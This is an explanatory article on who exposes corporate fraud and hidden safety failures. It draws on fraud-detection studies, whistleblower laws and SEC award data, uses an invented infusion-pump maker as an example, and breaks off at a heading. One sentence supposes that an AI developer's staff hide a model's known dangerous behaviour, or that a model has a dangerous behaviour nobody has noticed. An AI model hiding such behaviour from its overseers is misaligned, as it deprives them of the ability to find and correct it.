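# Who exposes hidden corporate fraud and safety failures, and which of them could expose a flaw inside an AI system

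## What it takes to bring a hidden failure to light

Companies have hidden false accounts and dangerous products for years before anyone outside learned of them. These failures came to light when an employee reported them, a journalist uncovered them, an investor bet against the shares and published the reasons, a regulator inspected, or an accident forced an inquiry. Each of these routes is a discovery channel, a type of person or institution through which a hidden failure becomes known. Researchers have their best records for financial fraud, because lawsuits, regulators' files and share prices leave traces they can count. Their work relies on a few legal and accounting terms.

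### Fraud, misstatement and restatement

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the country's listed companies and securities markets. Congress created it in 1934, after the 1929 stock market crash, and the laws it enforces require companies that sell securities to the public to tell the truth about their business.

In ordinary speech, fraud is deliberate deception for gain. Auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books, use a narrower definition. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, defines fraud as an intentional act that makes a company's financial statements materially false. Intent separates fraud from error. A misstatement is the false figure or claim, whether it came about by fraud or by mistake. *Assessing Materiality* (Munter, 2022), a statement of the SEC's accounting staff, repeats the Supreme Court's test that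 a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the whole body of information available.

When a company finds that it has published false accounts, it issues a formal correction called a restatement. Munter describes two kinds. If the error is material to the old accounts, the company must reissue them in a "Big R" restatement. If the error is minor in the old accounts but would distort the current year's, the company may revise the earlier figures in its next report, which is a "little r" restatement. Little r restatements grew from about 35 percent of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020. Some observers credit better internal controls, but Munter also reports that some companies' analyses looked biased towards the little r classification. Companies have reasons to prefer it, since executives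 can lose their bonuses and the share price can fall after a Big R restatement.

A securities class action is a lawsuit on behalf of all the investors who traded a company's shares while the company was allegedly misleading them. Lawyers call that time the class period, and an investor who prefers to sue alone may opt out, according to the SEC's investor notice *Class Actions* (2005).

Neither a restatement nor a lawsuit proves fraud. Karpoff (2017), in *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research*, used regulators' charges to identify fraud and checked four standard databases of restatements, investor lawsuits and SEC accounting releases against them. Between 2.6 and 42.6 percent of the entries involved fraud, depending on the database. Courts seldom settle whether fraud occurred. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, collected 216 alleged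 frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. None of the investors' lawsuits over them reached a verdict, partly because directors' insurance does not pay out once a court finds fraud. Some of the settlements came with findings of fraud, but in most of the 216 cases the company paid without admitting wrongdoing, so those cases legally remain allegations.

### The four requirements

Few people have all four things needed to expose a hidden failure: access to evidence, the skill to interpret it, a reason to act that outweighs what they stand to lose, and an audience that believes the claim and can act on it.

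Calder, an invented company, makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. It reports sales to 400 clinics, but 60 of them do not exist. Managers made them up to meet a sales target and count their fake orders as revenue.

A billing clerk notices, without looking for evidence of fraud, that sixty clinics never pay and that they share three postal addresses. She may not realise that the unpaid orders make the accounts false. If she does, she may lose her job for speaking up, and the manager she would report it to may be the person who invented the clinics.

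Reporters have readers, and a scoop would help their careers, but they don't have access to a company's books. Until someone gives them documents, they have only a rumour, and the company can sue if they print it.

A short seller, an investor who profits if a company's share price falls, has plenty of reason to look for hidden problems and usually the training to do it. She notices in Calder's published accounts that its sales are climbing but the cash it receives from customers is not. She can phone the clinics named in Calder's brochures, but she cannot see its internal records, and other investors discount her warnings because she makes money if they believe her.

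An inspector from the medical-device regulator can demand records on the spot and stop the production line, but he has come to check that the pumps deliver the right dose. Nobody has complained to him about sales, and he would not know how to interpret a sales ledger.

Together, these four people have everything they need to expose Calder's secret. The clerk's list of addresses would turn the reporter's rumour into a story and the short seller's suspicion into a case. A regulator with the right powers could then seize the ledger. Whether the secret comes out depends a good deal on whether any of them happen to meet.

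Dyck and colleagues estimated the effects of two of the requirements, incentive and access. They took the 152 cases that had not surfaced through the company's own board or managers and compared ten types of outsider or employee who could have exposed them. Types with a direct financial reward for exposure were 23 percentage points more likely to have exposed a case, types whose careers stood to gain were 11.5 points more likely, and types without inside access were 15 points less likely. The access effect vanished when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger penalties, which they took to mean that the effort of digging deters people from small cases but not from very large ones. The data include only frauds that somebody exposed, so employees who kept quiet are missing, and the consequences of speaking up are probably worse than the researchers observed. They offer no comparable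 estimates for skill or for an audience that believes the accusation, and the evidence on those comes from individual cases.

Auditors are a useful test of the scheme because they have ample access and skill, yet they exposed only about a tenth of those 152 frauds. They had reason to keep quiet, since half of the auditors who blew the whistle on a client lost that client within the year or soon after. When a fraud came out some other way, 14 to 15 percent of the auditors lost the account, against a usual rate of about 5 percent among large companies. So few auditors blew the whistle that the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap is wide, and the researchers found no significant sign that these auditors won new clients to make up for the loss. Auditors' access is also weaker than it looks. The PCAOB acknowledges in its standard that an audit rarely involves checking whether documents are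 genuine, and that an outside party colluding with managers can send the auditor a false confirmation. At Calder, a manager's friend with headed notepaper could send false confirmations for several clinics.

The Equity Funding fraud stayed hidden until 1973 because employees who reported it could not get anyone to act. The company sold life insurance and mutual funds, and its assets were largely fictitious. The Supreme Court described the events in its 1983 decision in *Dirks v. SEC*, which is available on FindLaw. Employees had complained to regulators, and the SEC had received allegations of false accounting as early as 1971, without result. On 6 March 1973 a former officer, Ronald Secrist, told Raymond Dirks, a New York analyst of insurance shares, about the fraud and urged him to verify it and make it public. Dirks flew to Los Angeles, where senior managers denied everything and some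 employees confirmed it. He pressed the *Wall Street Journal*'s bureau chief there to write about it, but the bureau chief declined because he did not believe so large a fraud could have gone unnoticed and he feared a libel suit. Meanwhile, Dirks told clients and other investors what he had heard, and some of them sold their shares. In two weeks the share price fell from $26 to under $15.

The falling share price prompted action after two years of complaints had failed to. The New York Stock Exchange halted trading on 27 March, and California's insurance authorities impounded the company's records and found evidence of the fraud. The SEC's complaint and the *Journal*'s front-page story came only after that. The story ran on 2 April and relied largely on material that Dirks had assembled. Twenty-two people pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. The SEC also censured Dirks for passing inside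 information to investors who then sold, and he had to go to the Supreme Court to clear his name. Employees, regulators and journalists had all had clues to the fraud, but the employees could not get anyone with power to act, the regulators did not pursue the allegations, and the journalists at the *Journal*, who could have told the public, did not believe their source.

### The stages of a case

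A case like this can be divided into five stages: the failure begins, someone first suspects it, someone first publishes about it, someone proves it, and the company admits it. Suspicion mostly requires access, publication requires courage and an audience, and proof usually requires the legal power to seize records.

*Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) traces how one fraud came to light. Computer Associates, a US software company, misreported more than $500 million of revenue between 1998 and 2000, in part by holding its quarters open past their end dates and counting later sales in them. Many people inside the company had noticed, and staff joked that March, June, September and December had 35 days. The *New York Times* reported the practice on 29 April 2001, using former employees and analysts as sources, and the shares fell 8.8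 percent against the market in a day. The SEC soon began an investigation. The first restatement and the first investor lawsuit came in February 2002, about ten months after the article, and the SEC's first accounting enforcement release came in January 2004. New information about the fraud reached the public on 49 days, the last of them in October 2010.

Here the company corrected its accounts almost two years before the regulator issued a formal finding, so the stages do not always happen in the order listed. Some never happen, as the settlements without admission show. The process is also slow. Karpoff's later and larger count covers 1,243 cases in which US authorities penalised a company for financial misrepresentation. On average, each case involved 10.4 public events spread over several years. Cases appear in the four standard databases an average of 109 to 1,008 days after the public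 first heard of them, depending on the database. People who treat the date of the lawsuit as the date of discovery therefore tend to credit lawyers with what a reporter or an employee had already done.

This is why "who exposed it?" has several correct answers. For Equity Funding, the answer could be the employees who complained first, Secrist, Dirks, the California insurance officials who found the proof, or the newspaper that told the general public. Even the Supreme Court justices disagreed. Harry Blackmun, in dissent, made little of Dirks's part, and the majority accused him of rewriting history. The case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is similarly ambiguous. The press called Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, the whistleblower. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, because they look for the first detector, the party whose action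 started the chain of events that made the failure public. That definition suits the question of how exposure begins, but someone who wants to know what it takes to convict would do better to study the stage of proof.

### Concealed failures and unknown flaws

Every case so far has been a concealed failure, meaning a fraud or defect that someone inside the company knows of and hides. A concealed failure can leak because the people who know about it may resign, fall out with one another, get frightened or keep copies. Hiding something also tends to leave signs in the records. The PCAOB standard gives examples, such as a missing important contract or a ledger that does not reconcile with the main accounts, but notes that honest mistakes can produce the same signs.

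Suppose that Calder's pump also has a software fault that makes it deliver a double dose if a nurse changes the battery halfway through an infusion. No engineer has tried that sequence. This is an unknown flaw, a defect that nobody inside or outside the company has noticed. The clerk has nothing to report, the reporter cannot obtain a document that no one has written, and the published accounts show no sign of the fault. No reward, however large, would bring in an informant. The fault can come to light only if somebody tests the pump under that condition, or if a patient gets a double dose and somebody traces the harm to the battery change.

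Accountants distinguish fraud from error by what a person intended when the false figure was entered. The distinction between a concealed failure and an unknown flaw is similar, but it depends on who knows about the problem now. If a bookkeeper misapplies a rule, the flaw is unknown at first, and it becomes a concealed failure once a colleague spots it and the managers decide to say nothing. Some cases fall in between. Munter's staff "not infrequently" heard companies that had found an error argue that investors had no use for the figure anyway. The flaw in the pump could also fall in between after the first puzzling report from a ward.

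The two kinds of failure also call for different searches. The PCAOB standard notes that procedures that work well for finding errors may not work for fraud. This is because a dishonest manager may forge evidence such as shipping documents. A tester looking for unknown flaws can generally trust the records but has to guess where to look, while an investigator of a concealed failure may know where to look but be unable to trust what she finds there.

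The research on who detects fraud covers only failures that somebody could have known about and leaked. Dyck and colleagues excluded 14 cases from their sample because the company could not have known of the coming trouble when it made the optimistic statement over which investors later sued. That was the right decision for a study of fraud, but it means that their figures on employees, journalists and the rest don't measure how well any of these people would expose a defect that no one has seen.

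Staff at an AI developer may know that a model behaves dangerously in certain conditions and keep it quiet, or the trained model may have a dangerous behaviour that no one, at the developer or elsewhere, has noticed.

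## How studies decide who exposed a fraud, and what they found

Research on who exposes corporate fraud usually starts with a count that Dyck and colleagues published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The research index EconPapers lists nearly 500 works that cite it. Their main finding was that no single type of person or institution exposed more than a fifth of the cases. That finding depends on which lawsuits they counted as frauds and how they decided who had exposed each one.

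### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 cases

Dyck and colleagues used a Stanford University database of securities class actions to collect the 2,171 suits filed between 1996 and 2004. They reasoned that US law firms sue almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a fraud big enough to matter to investors is very unlikely to surface without a suit. They were more worried that many suits are baseless.

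They kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which are rich and well insured enough to be worth suing. This left 501 cases. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, but kept those that lawyers had abandoned because the company went bankrupt. They also dropped suits that settled for less than $3 million, the threshold earlier researchers had used to separate nuisance claims from serious ones. Removing several kinds of Wall Street scandal in which the company's own managers had not started the fraud brought the total to 230. Finally, they removed 14 cases in which the company could not have foreseen the trouble, leaving 216.

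The resulting sample covers more than the word "fraud" suggests. The *Internet Appendix for “Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?”* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) summarises the cases, and about two-fifths of them involved no correction of the accounts. For example, investors accused the pharmacy chain CVS of talking up its expansion without disclosing that a national shortage of pharmacists was forcing it to scale back. GTECH, which supplied the terminals for the UK's National Lottery, is in the sample because an employee told the Lottery that a computer fault had caused errors in tens of thousands of prizes between 1994 and 1998, and that the company had known of the fault since correcting it in 1998. A software fault of this kind probably starts out unknown, but by the time the employee spoke up, the company was concealing this one.

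In some cases it is hard to say that anyone detected a lie. Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon was heading for a credit squeeze and might run out of money. Amazon later cut its forecasts and settled with its investors for $27.5 million, and the researchers credit Suria with exposing the case. He had read the accounts sceptically and made a gloomy prediction. The analyst who exposed Fore Systems, a maker of network equipment, had similarly forecast weak sales in Japan. Only 43 percent of the cases analysts exposed involved a restatement, compared with 88 percent of those auditors exposed and all of those the SEC exposed. So when the researchers credit an analyst, they often mean that he was the first to point out that a company was doing worse than its managers claimed.

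### Deciding who came first

For each of the 216 cases, the researchers searched a news archive from three months before the alleged fraud began until the settlement, and read about 800 articles. A law student and at least one of the three researchers each coded the case independently, and all three researchers discussed the hard cases until they agreed. A year later they divided up the cases and coded them again without looking at the first round. They also sent colleagues at other universities a 70-page document of the most revealing news extracts and asked anyone who knew more to correct them.

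In the Enron case, the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* as the first detector. In the autumn of 2000 it published an article in which Jonathan Weil questioned whether the profits of energy traders such as Enron were merely products of their accounting, which counted the estimated future profit on long-term trades straight away. James Chanos, a short seller, later told a committee of the US House of Representatives that his involvement with Enron began that October, when a friend pointed the article out to him. *Fortune* and the *New York Times* published sceptical articles some months later, while short sellers examined the entities through which Enron financed itself. Sherron Watkins supplied inside information after others had started this process, and the researchers don't dismiss contributions like hers.

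Naming Weil as the person who exposed Enron is defensible, but it gives more credit for raising a question than for answering it. He wrote about a group of companies, and the public did not learn that Enron had misstated its assets by billions of dollars until about a year later. A study that looked for the first person to show that the assets were false would name someone else.

In some cases it was less clear than in Enron who had exposed the fraud, so the researchers labeled a case a "smoking gun" when the evidence pointed plainly to one party. They applied the label to 112 of the 152 cases that came to light from outside the board and management. They credited a newspaper only if its story cited no other source, not even an anonymous employee, and called the case a smoking gun only if the article showed that the reporters had made the discovery themselves. The researchers admit that an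 employee may still have secretly tipped off a reporter, in which case their figures understate what employees did and overstate what the press did.

The researchers also used share prices to check the dates they had chosen. For each company, they measured how far the shares moved, after allowing for the market as a whole, on the date of the article they had identified as the exposure and on each of the 15 days before and after it. On average the shares lost 20 percent in the two days around the chosen date, with few notable falls in the days before. A second version, in which a handful of collapses could not dominate the average, showed a smaller fall at the same point. Class actions tend to follow steep falls, so every company in the sample was likely to have had one at some time, but these falls came on the dates the researchers had picked from reading the news. This supports their choice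 of dates but doesn't show who exposed the fraud, because the shares would have dropped on the same day if an employee had secretly given a reporter the story.

### The rule for short sellers

Short sellers have good reasons to stay out of the news. Those who go public may be sued for spreading false information, and companies may stop talking to them. The researchers therefore looked for signs of their trading. They compared average short interest in the three months before the exposure with its level over the previous year. If it was more than three standard deviations higher, which is far outside its normal range, they reassigned the case to short sellers, whoever had received the credit before.

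The rule raised the number of short-seller cases from 5 to 22. Of the 17 it added, ten had first been credited to the company's own board or managers, three to analysts, two to journalists and two to clients or competitors. One of the journalists was Herb Greenberg of the *San Francisco Chronicle*. He read a filing by 3Com, a maker of network equipment, and noticed that monthly revenue at US Robotics, a company it was taking over, had dropped from around $200 million to around $7 million for the two months before the merger. The researchers first credited the newspaper, then moved the case to short sellers because short interest in 3Com had been unusually high.

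This is the weakest step in the method. A jump in short interest shows that some investors expected bad news, but not that they told anybody. They may just have read the same filing as Greenberg. The researchers consider the adjusted figures more credible than the unadjusted ones, but acknowledge that the rule favors short sellers.

The adjustment also explains an apparent contradiction in their figures. In the text they attribute 34 percent of the 216 cases to the company's own board and managers, which would leave 142 for everybody else, but they analyse 152. The 34 percent (74 cases) is the share before the adjustment. After it, the company accounts for 64 cases, or 30 percent, leaving the 152 they analyse.

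### Who exposed the 152

The table gives the number of cases each type of detector found first, then its percentage share of the cases that came to light from outside the board and management. Employees below top management count as outsiders here.

| First detector | Cases | Share before the short-seller rule | Share after the rule | Share weighted by penalties | Share of "smoking gun" cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
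| Employees | 26 | 18.3 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Short sellers | 22 | 3.5 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| Analysts | 21 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 15.2 |
| Media | 20 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 11.6 |
| Auditors | 16 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| SEC | 10 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Equity holders | 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
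| Law firms | 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Employees narrowly lead every count that treats cases equally. With only 152 cases, chance could move their 17 percent by about six points in either direction, so the order of the top five means little. The figures also changed with how the researchers classified cases. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues gave employees 19 percent, industry regulators 16 percent and auditors 14 percent. The broad pattern stayed the same. Six types of detector each exposed at least a tenth of the cases and together exposed 82 percent, while banks and stock exchanges exposed none. The SEC and investors' lawyers, whose job is to pursue securities fraud, together exposed 10 percent.

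The fifth column weights each case by the fines and settlements that followed. The median was $34 million, but Enron's came to $7.4 billion and those of Cendant, a travel and property group, to $9.7 billion, so the researchers capped the largest tenth to keep a few cases from dominating the results. Weighting made little difference to most types, but it raised the media's share from 13 to 24 percent because the median penalty in cases that journalists exposed was $145.5 million, against $36.3 million for employees and $16.5 million for auditors. The companies that journalists exposed were unusually large before the exposure, with median assets of $11.4 billion against $4.3 billion for all 152. This fits the researchers' explanation that reporters choose big companies because they make better stories, though front-page coverage might also increase settlements.

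Auditors exposed a larger share of frauds after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the collapses of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act tightened the rules on audits and company accounts. Auditors had exposed 7 of 114 cases (6 percent) before it and exposed 9 of 38 (24 percent) afterwards. At the old rate, they would have exposed two or three of those 38. The SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent, but it exposed only six cases before the act and four after, so the rise could easily be chance. The employees' share fell from 18 to 13 percent, although the new law protected whistleblowers from dismissal.

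The researchers can't tell which change led auditors to expose more fraud. The Act required independent directors to hire and fire auditors, banned auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, and made them assess internal controls. In the same period, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, showed other audit firms what they could lose. Andersen's collapse also meant that many companies had to change auditors. At the mortgage company Freddie Mac, PricewaterhouseCoopers replaced Andersen, questioned the accounts and told the company to restate them. Three top executives then lost their jobs. Some of the rise may therefore come from new auditors examining existing accounts, an effect that would fade.

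### Testing who ought to find fraud

Dyck and colleagues asked whether the pattern fitted any existing theory. Lawyers tend to assume that auditors and the SEC will find fraud, because the law gives them the job. Others expect private law firms to find it, because they earn a share of any settlement. Economists have argued that shareholders will find it, because their money is at risk, as will the analysts and auditors who work on their behalf.

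To compare these ideas the researchers used a conditional logit, a statistical model of a choice among fixed alternatives. They treated each fraud as a contest among the ten types in the table, exactly one of which exposed it. Each type gets a score, *s*, according to its characteristics, and the probability that type *j* exposes the fraud is

P(*j*) = exp(*s*ⱼ) ÷ the sum of exp(*s*) over all ten types.

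They described the types with yes-or-no variables. Short sellers count as having a direct financial reward, as do employees in healthcare, where qui tam suits are common. Analysts, auditors, regulators, law firms, journalists and the SEC count as having a possible career gain. Only employees and auditors count as having inside access, because they were the only types whose information in the actual cases came mostly from inside the company. In the version the researchers used for their main estimates, a direct reward adds 0.949 to a type's score, a possible career gain adds 0.464, and a lack of inside access subtracts 0.596. Having investors' money at stake, as shareholders, analysts and auditors do, subtracts 0.167, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

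These scores produce the effects of 23, 11.5 and 15 percentage points for reward, career and access, respectively. When the researchers weighted cases by penalty, the career effect rose to about 18 points, which again suggests that people build reputations by exposing large frauds. The traditional theories did badly in an earlier version that had separate variables for them. Types with a legal duty to find fraud scored significantly lower than their other characteristics would predict, and law firms scored lower still.

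The model is crude, however. Journalists, law firms, industry regulators and the SEC have the same answers to every yes-or-no question, so it predicts the same number of cases for each, when the actual numbers are 20, 5, 20 and 10. The estimates also depend on which other variables are in the equation. For example, the career coefficient falls by more than half when the researchers leave out the variables for legal duty and law firms.

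The reward effect relies on the disputed rule about short sellers. In 29 of the 152 cases, the detector had a direct financial reward: 22 short sellers and 7 healthcare employees. The researchers counted 17 of the 22 short sellers because short interest jumped, not because anyone saw them expose a fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent elsewhere. The estimate for employees is more reliable because the short-interest rule added nobody to either figure.

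### Frauds against the employer

The other widely quoted figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for people who investigate fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases. Internal audit came next with 15 percent, then managers' reviews with 13 percent, while external audit uncovered only about 2 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent, so employees' tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the cases.

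That 43 percent and the 17 percent for employees can both be right, because the two studies cover different crimes. The ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job to enrich oneself by misusing the employer's resources. Ninety percent of its cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, while 6 percent involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000. In most of these cases the company is the victim, whereas in the class actions the company had allegedly misled its investors.

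The difference affects whether an employee can rely on a manager to act on a report. If a storeman at Calder, the invented pump maker, is stealing pumps and selling them, a manager who hears about it from a colleague has good reason to act. But if the colleague reports the 60 clinics that don't exist, the manager may be the person who made them up. In the ACFE's cases, people who gave tips without using a formal hotline most often went to their direct supervisor, and the fraud usually stayed private. Someone alerted the media after the discovery in only 1 percent of the cases.

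The two studies also differ in that the ACFE includes frauds that organisations discovered themselves, while Dyck and colleagues excluded the 64 cases that surfaced through boards and managers before calculating their shares. Employees exposed 12 percent of all 216 cases, which is probably too low, because a report to a supervisor leaves no trace in the newspapers if the company later announces the problem itself. When the researchers could find an employee behind such an announcement, they credited the employee rather than the company. At Enterasys Networks, a finance executive whom the company never named found a $4 million contract that it should not have counted as revenue, and a later inquiry found $153 million of overstated revenue. Dyck and colleagues coded that case to an employee, although the company announced the news.

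External auditors' share in the ACFE survey is low for a similar reason. They look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and most thefts by staff are too small for that. The frauds they did find were larger than most, with a median loss above $300,000. The survey has its own selection problem, since fraud examiners chose which of their cases to submit, and the ACFE does not claim that these cases represent all fraud. Neither study includes frauds that nobody found.

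### Smaller companies and other countries

Large US companies attract analysts and reporters, so outsiders may matter less in exposing fraud elsewhere. In an appendix, Dyck and colleagues compare their sample with three samples of much smaller companies. They count the company itself as the source of the news in 32 percent of their own cases, against 49 and 58 percent in two samples of restatements that a US government audit office had compiled, and 71 percent in a sample of companies that the SEC had penalised. The median market value was about $3.5 billion in their sample, $214 million among the restating companies and $262 million among the penalised ones. They argue that outsiders watch large companies more closely, and that fuller press coverage makes it easier to find out who forced the board to act. If the second argument is right, some of the difference reflects better records of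 the cases at large companies rather than who exposed the fraud.

Dyck and colleagues warned governments against copying a single American institution, such as the SEC or the class action, because US fraud detection relied on many kinds of people who complemented one another. *Who detects corporate fraud under the thriving of the new media?* (Sun, Sun and Wu, 2021) studied frauds at companies listed in China between 2006 and 2015 and found that the media were the most important external means of exposing them. Analysts and short sellers seldom exposed a company. Yet companies with abnormal short selling were more likely to be exposed, which could mean that short sellers pass on what they know or that they notice the same warning signs as journalists. Dyck and colleagues would have credited many such cases to the short sellers, so some of the difference between the two countries may come from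 how the studies assigned credit.

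## Employees who report: access, rewards and retaliation

Managers who commit fraud need employees to carry out tasks such as raising false invoices, backdating contracts or falsely assuring an auditor that a warehouse is full. Dyck and colleagues argue that managers can commit few frauds, if any, without several employees knowing, and that most of those employees don't benefit. Employees come across the evidence while doing their ordinary work. At the power company Northeast Utilities, for example, an employee ran into managers' misconduct while trying to maintain operating safety standards. An investor, by contrast, has to search for the same evidence without knowing whether it exists.

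Finding the evidence costs an employee almost nothing, but reporting it can end a career.

### What happens to people who report

Dyck and colleagues examined 27 cases in which an employee blew the whistle, one more than in their main count. They report that 45 percent of these employees hid their names in the introduction, but 37 percent in the section on employees. The lower figure fits their other percentages, which all give whole numbers of people if 17 of the 27 came forward by name. Of the named whistleblowers, 82 percent (14 of the 17) said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Many also reported having to change industries, and often towns, to escape harassment. James Bingham exposed false accounts at Xerox, and his lawyer said that no large American company would employ him again.

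In 29 percent of the named cases, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal. The researchers could not tell whether employers had fired these people for raising the problem internally, or whether they went public in revenge for a dismissal they thought unfair. Companies often allege revenge to discredit a whistleblower, but a person with a grudge may still have accurate documents.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, tested whether the fear of losing a job keeps people quiet. US states set their own unemployment benefits and raise them at different times. When a state raised its benefits, employees there sent more complaints about unsafe workplaces to the federal safety regulator. Higher benefits don't make workplaces more dangerous, so the most likely explanation is that workers felt better able to afford losing their jobs. However,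 safety complaints are easier to make than accusations of false accounting, and a few months of benefits would do little for someone whose whole industry refuses to hire them.

### Telling a manager or a hotline

Suppose the billing clerk at Calder, the invented pump maker, decides to report the 60 clinics that don't exist. She will probably start with her direct supervisor, as 32 percent of the people who didn't use a formal hotline did in the ACFE survey. The supervisor then decides whether to act on her report. Nobody pays her for reporting, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects her by barring listed companies from punishing staff who report suspected securities fraud to a manager or to the government. If Calder sacks her, she has 180 days to complain to the US Labor Department, which can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages.

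A hotline takes the decision away from her supervisor. The same act requires the audit committee of a listed company, a group of independent directors, to set up a way for staff to raise concerns about the accounts confidentially and anonymously. In the ACFE's cases, organisations with a formal reporting system had a median loss of $100,000 and found the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Organisations that set up hotlines probably have better controls in general, so the hotlines may not explain the whole difference.

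Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than 1.2 million reports that employees made through internal systems at over 1,000 listed US companies. Companies where use of the system was one standard deviation above average had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. A low number of reports may therefore mean that staff don't trust the system, rather than that the company has little wrongdoing. The study doesn't establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because staff may simply report more at well-run companies.

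Hotlines are least useful when the fraud starts with senior executives. Sherron Watkins reported her concerns about Enron's accounts to the company's chairman, who had little reason to welcome them.

### Telling a regulator

An employee could report to a government agency, which decides whether to inspect. Most agencies pay nothing for information. Protection from retaliation depends on the industry, since Congress has passed separate laws for airlines, nuclear plants, railways and others.

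In 2015 Congress allowed rewards for information about vehicle defects, and in 2021 the highway safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Few other safety regulators can offer similar rewards.

### The SEC's awards

If Calder is a listed company, its invented sales are also securities fraud, and the clerk can apply for an award from the SEC. Congress created the award programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the rules. The whistleblower must volunteer original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions. The SEC must then pay between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects, shared among everyone who qualifies. The staff recommend an award,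 the commissioners decide, and the money comes from a fund financed by wrongdoers' penalties.

Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if it expects that award to be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing that counts against it. If the SEC collected $10 million from Calder, the clerk could expect $3 million. For larger awards the commissioners weigh how significant the information was, how much the whistleblower helped investigators and whether she also used the company's internal reporting system. They pay less to people who delayed without good reason or took part in the misconduct. In 2025 they cut eight awards for delay and four for taking part.

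The SEC rejects most claims for whistleblower awards. In the year to September 2025 it granted awards to 48 people and refused 275. It refuses people who came forward only after investigators had asked them for information, and people whose tips its staff never used. It also pays no award if it collects no money. One whistleblower helped staff understand complicated transactions, identified the key witnesses and assisted with subpoenas, but the SEC had recovered no money by the time of its order.

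The SEC issued 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The other figures below come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

| Year to September | Tips received | Whistleblower awards | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
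| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

These award totals vary widely because a few large cases dominate them. In 2023 a single person received $279 million. The totals also reflect cases that began years earlier, so the recent fall in enforcement will probably reduce awards later in the decade. The SEC obtained orders for only about $1.1 billion in 2026, and whistleblowers can claim a share only of the money it collects.

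Dodd-Frank lets a person report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer and entitles someone whose employer retaliates to double back pay. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. If the clerk tells her supervisor and Calder sacks her before she has written to the SEC, she has only the weaker remedies of Sarbanes-Oxley. The awards may favour internal reporting, but the law on dismissal gives her a reason to contact the SEC first.

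### Suing on the government's behalf

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly bills the federal government falsely owes three times the loss plus penalties. A private person can sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit, and keep part of the recovery, typically 15 to 30 percent. She files her complaint under seal, so the company does not learn of it at first, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. If it declines, she may continue the case alone, usually for a larger percentage. The act entitles her to reinstatement and double back pay if her employer punishes her, but her name usually becomes public when the judge lifts the seal.

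Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits under the False Claims Act in the year to September 2025, the most in any year, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments under the act, including those in suits from earlier years, also reached a record $6.8 billion. More than $5.3 billion of this came from qui tam suits and more than $5.7 billion from health care matters, two categories that overlap. The government has not received all of the money, because the total includes judgments that companies are still appealing, among them $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

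Dyck and colleagues found that successful qui tam whistleblowers in their sample received $46.7 million on average, but there were only three awards, two of $35 million and one of $70 million. The suits took between five and ten years. A clerk deciding whether to report would have to weigh a small chance of a large award within a decade against the likely loss of her salary now.

The Calder clerk could not bring a qui tam suit. Her company lied to its shareholders about the 60 clinics but charged the government nothing for them. If Calder had billed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, for pumps it never delivered, she could have claimed a share of the recovery with the same kind of evidence.

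### Telling the press

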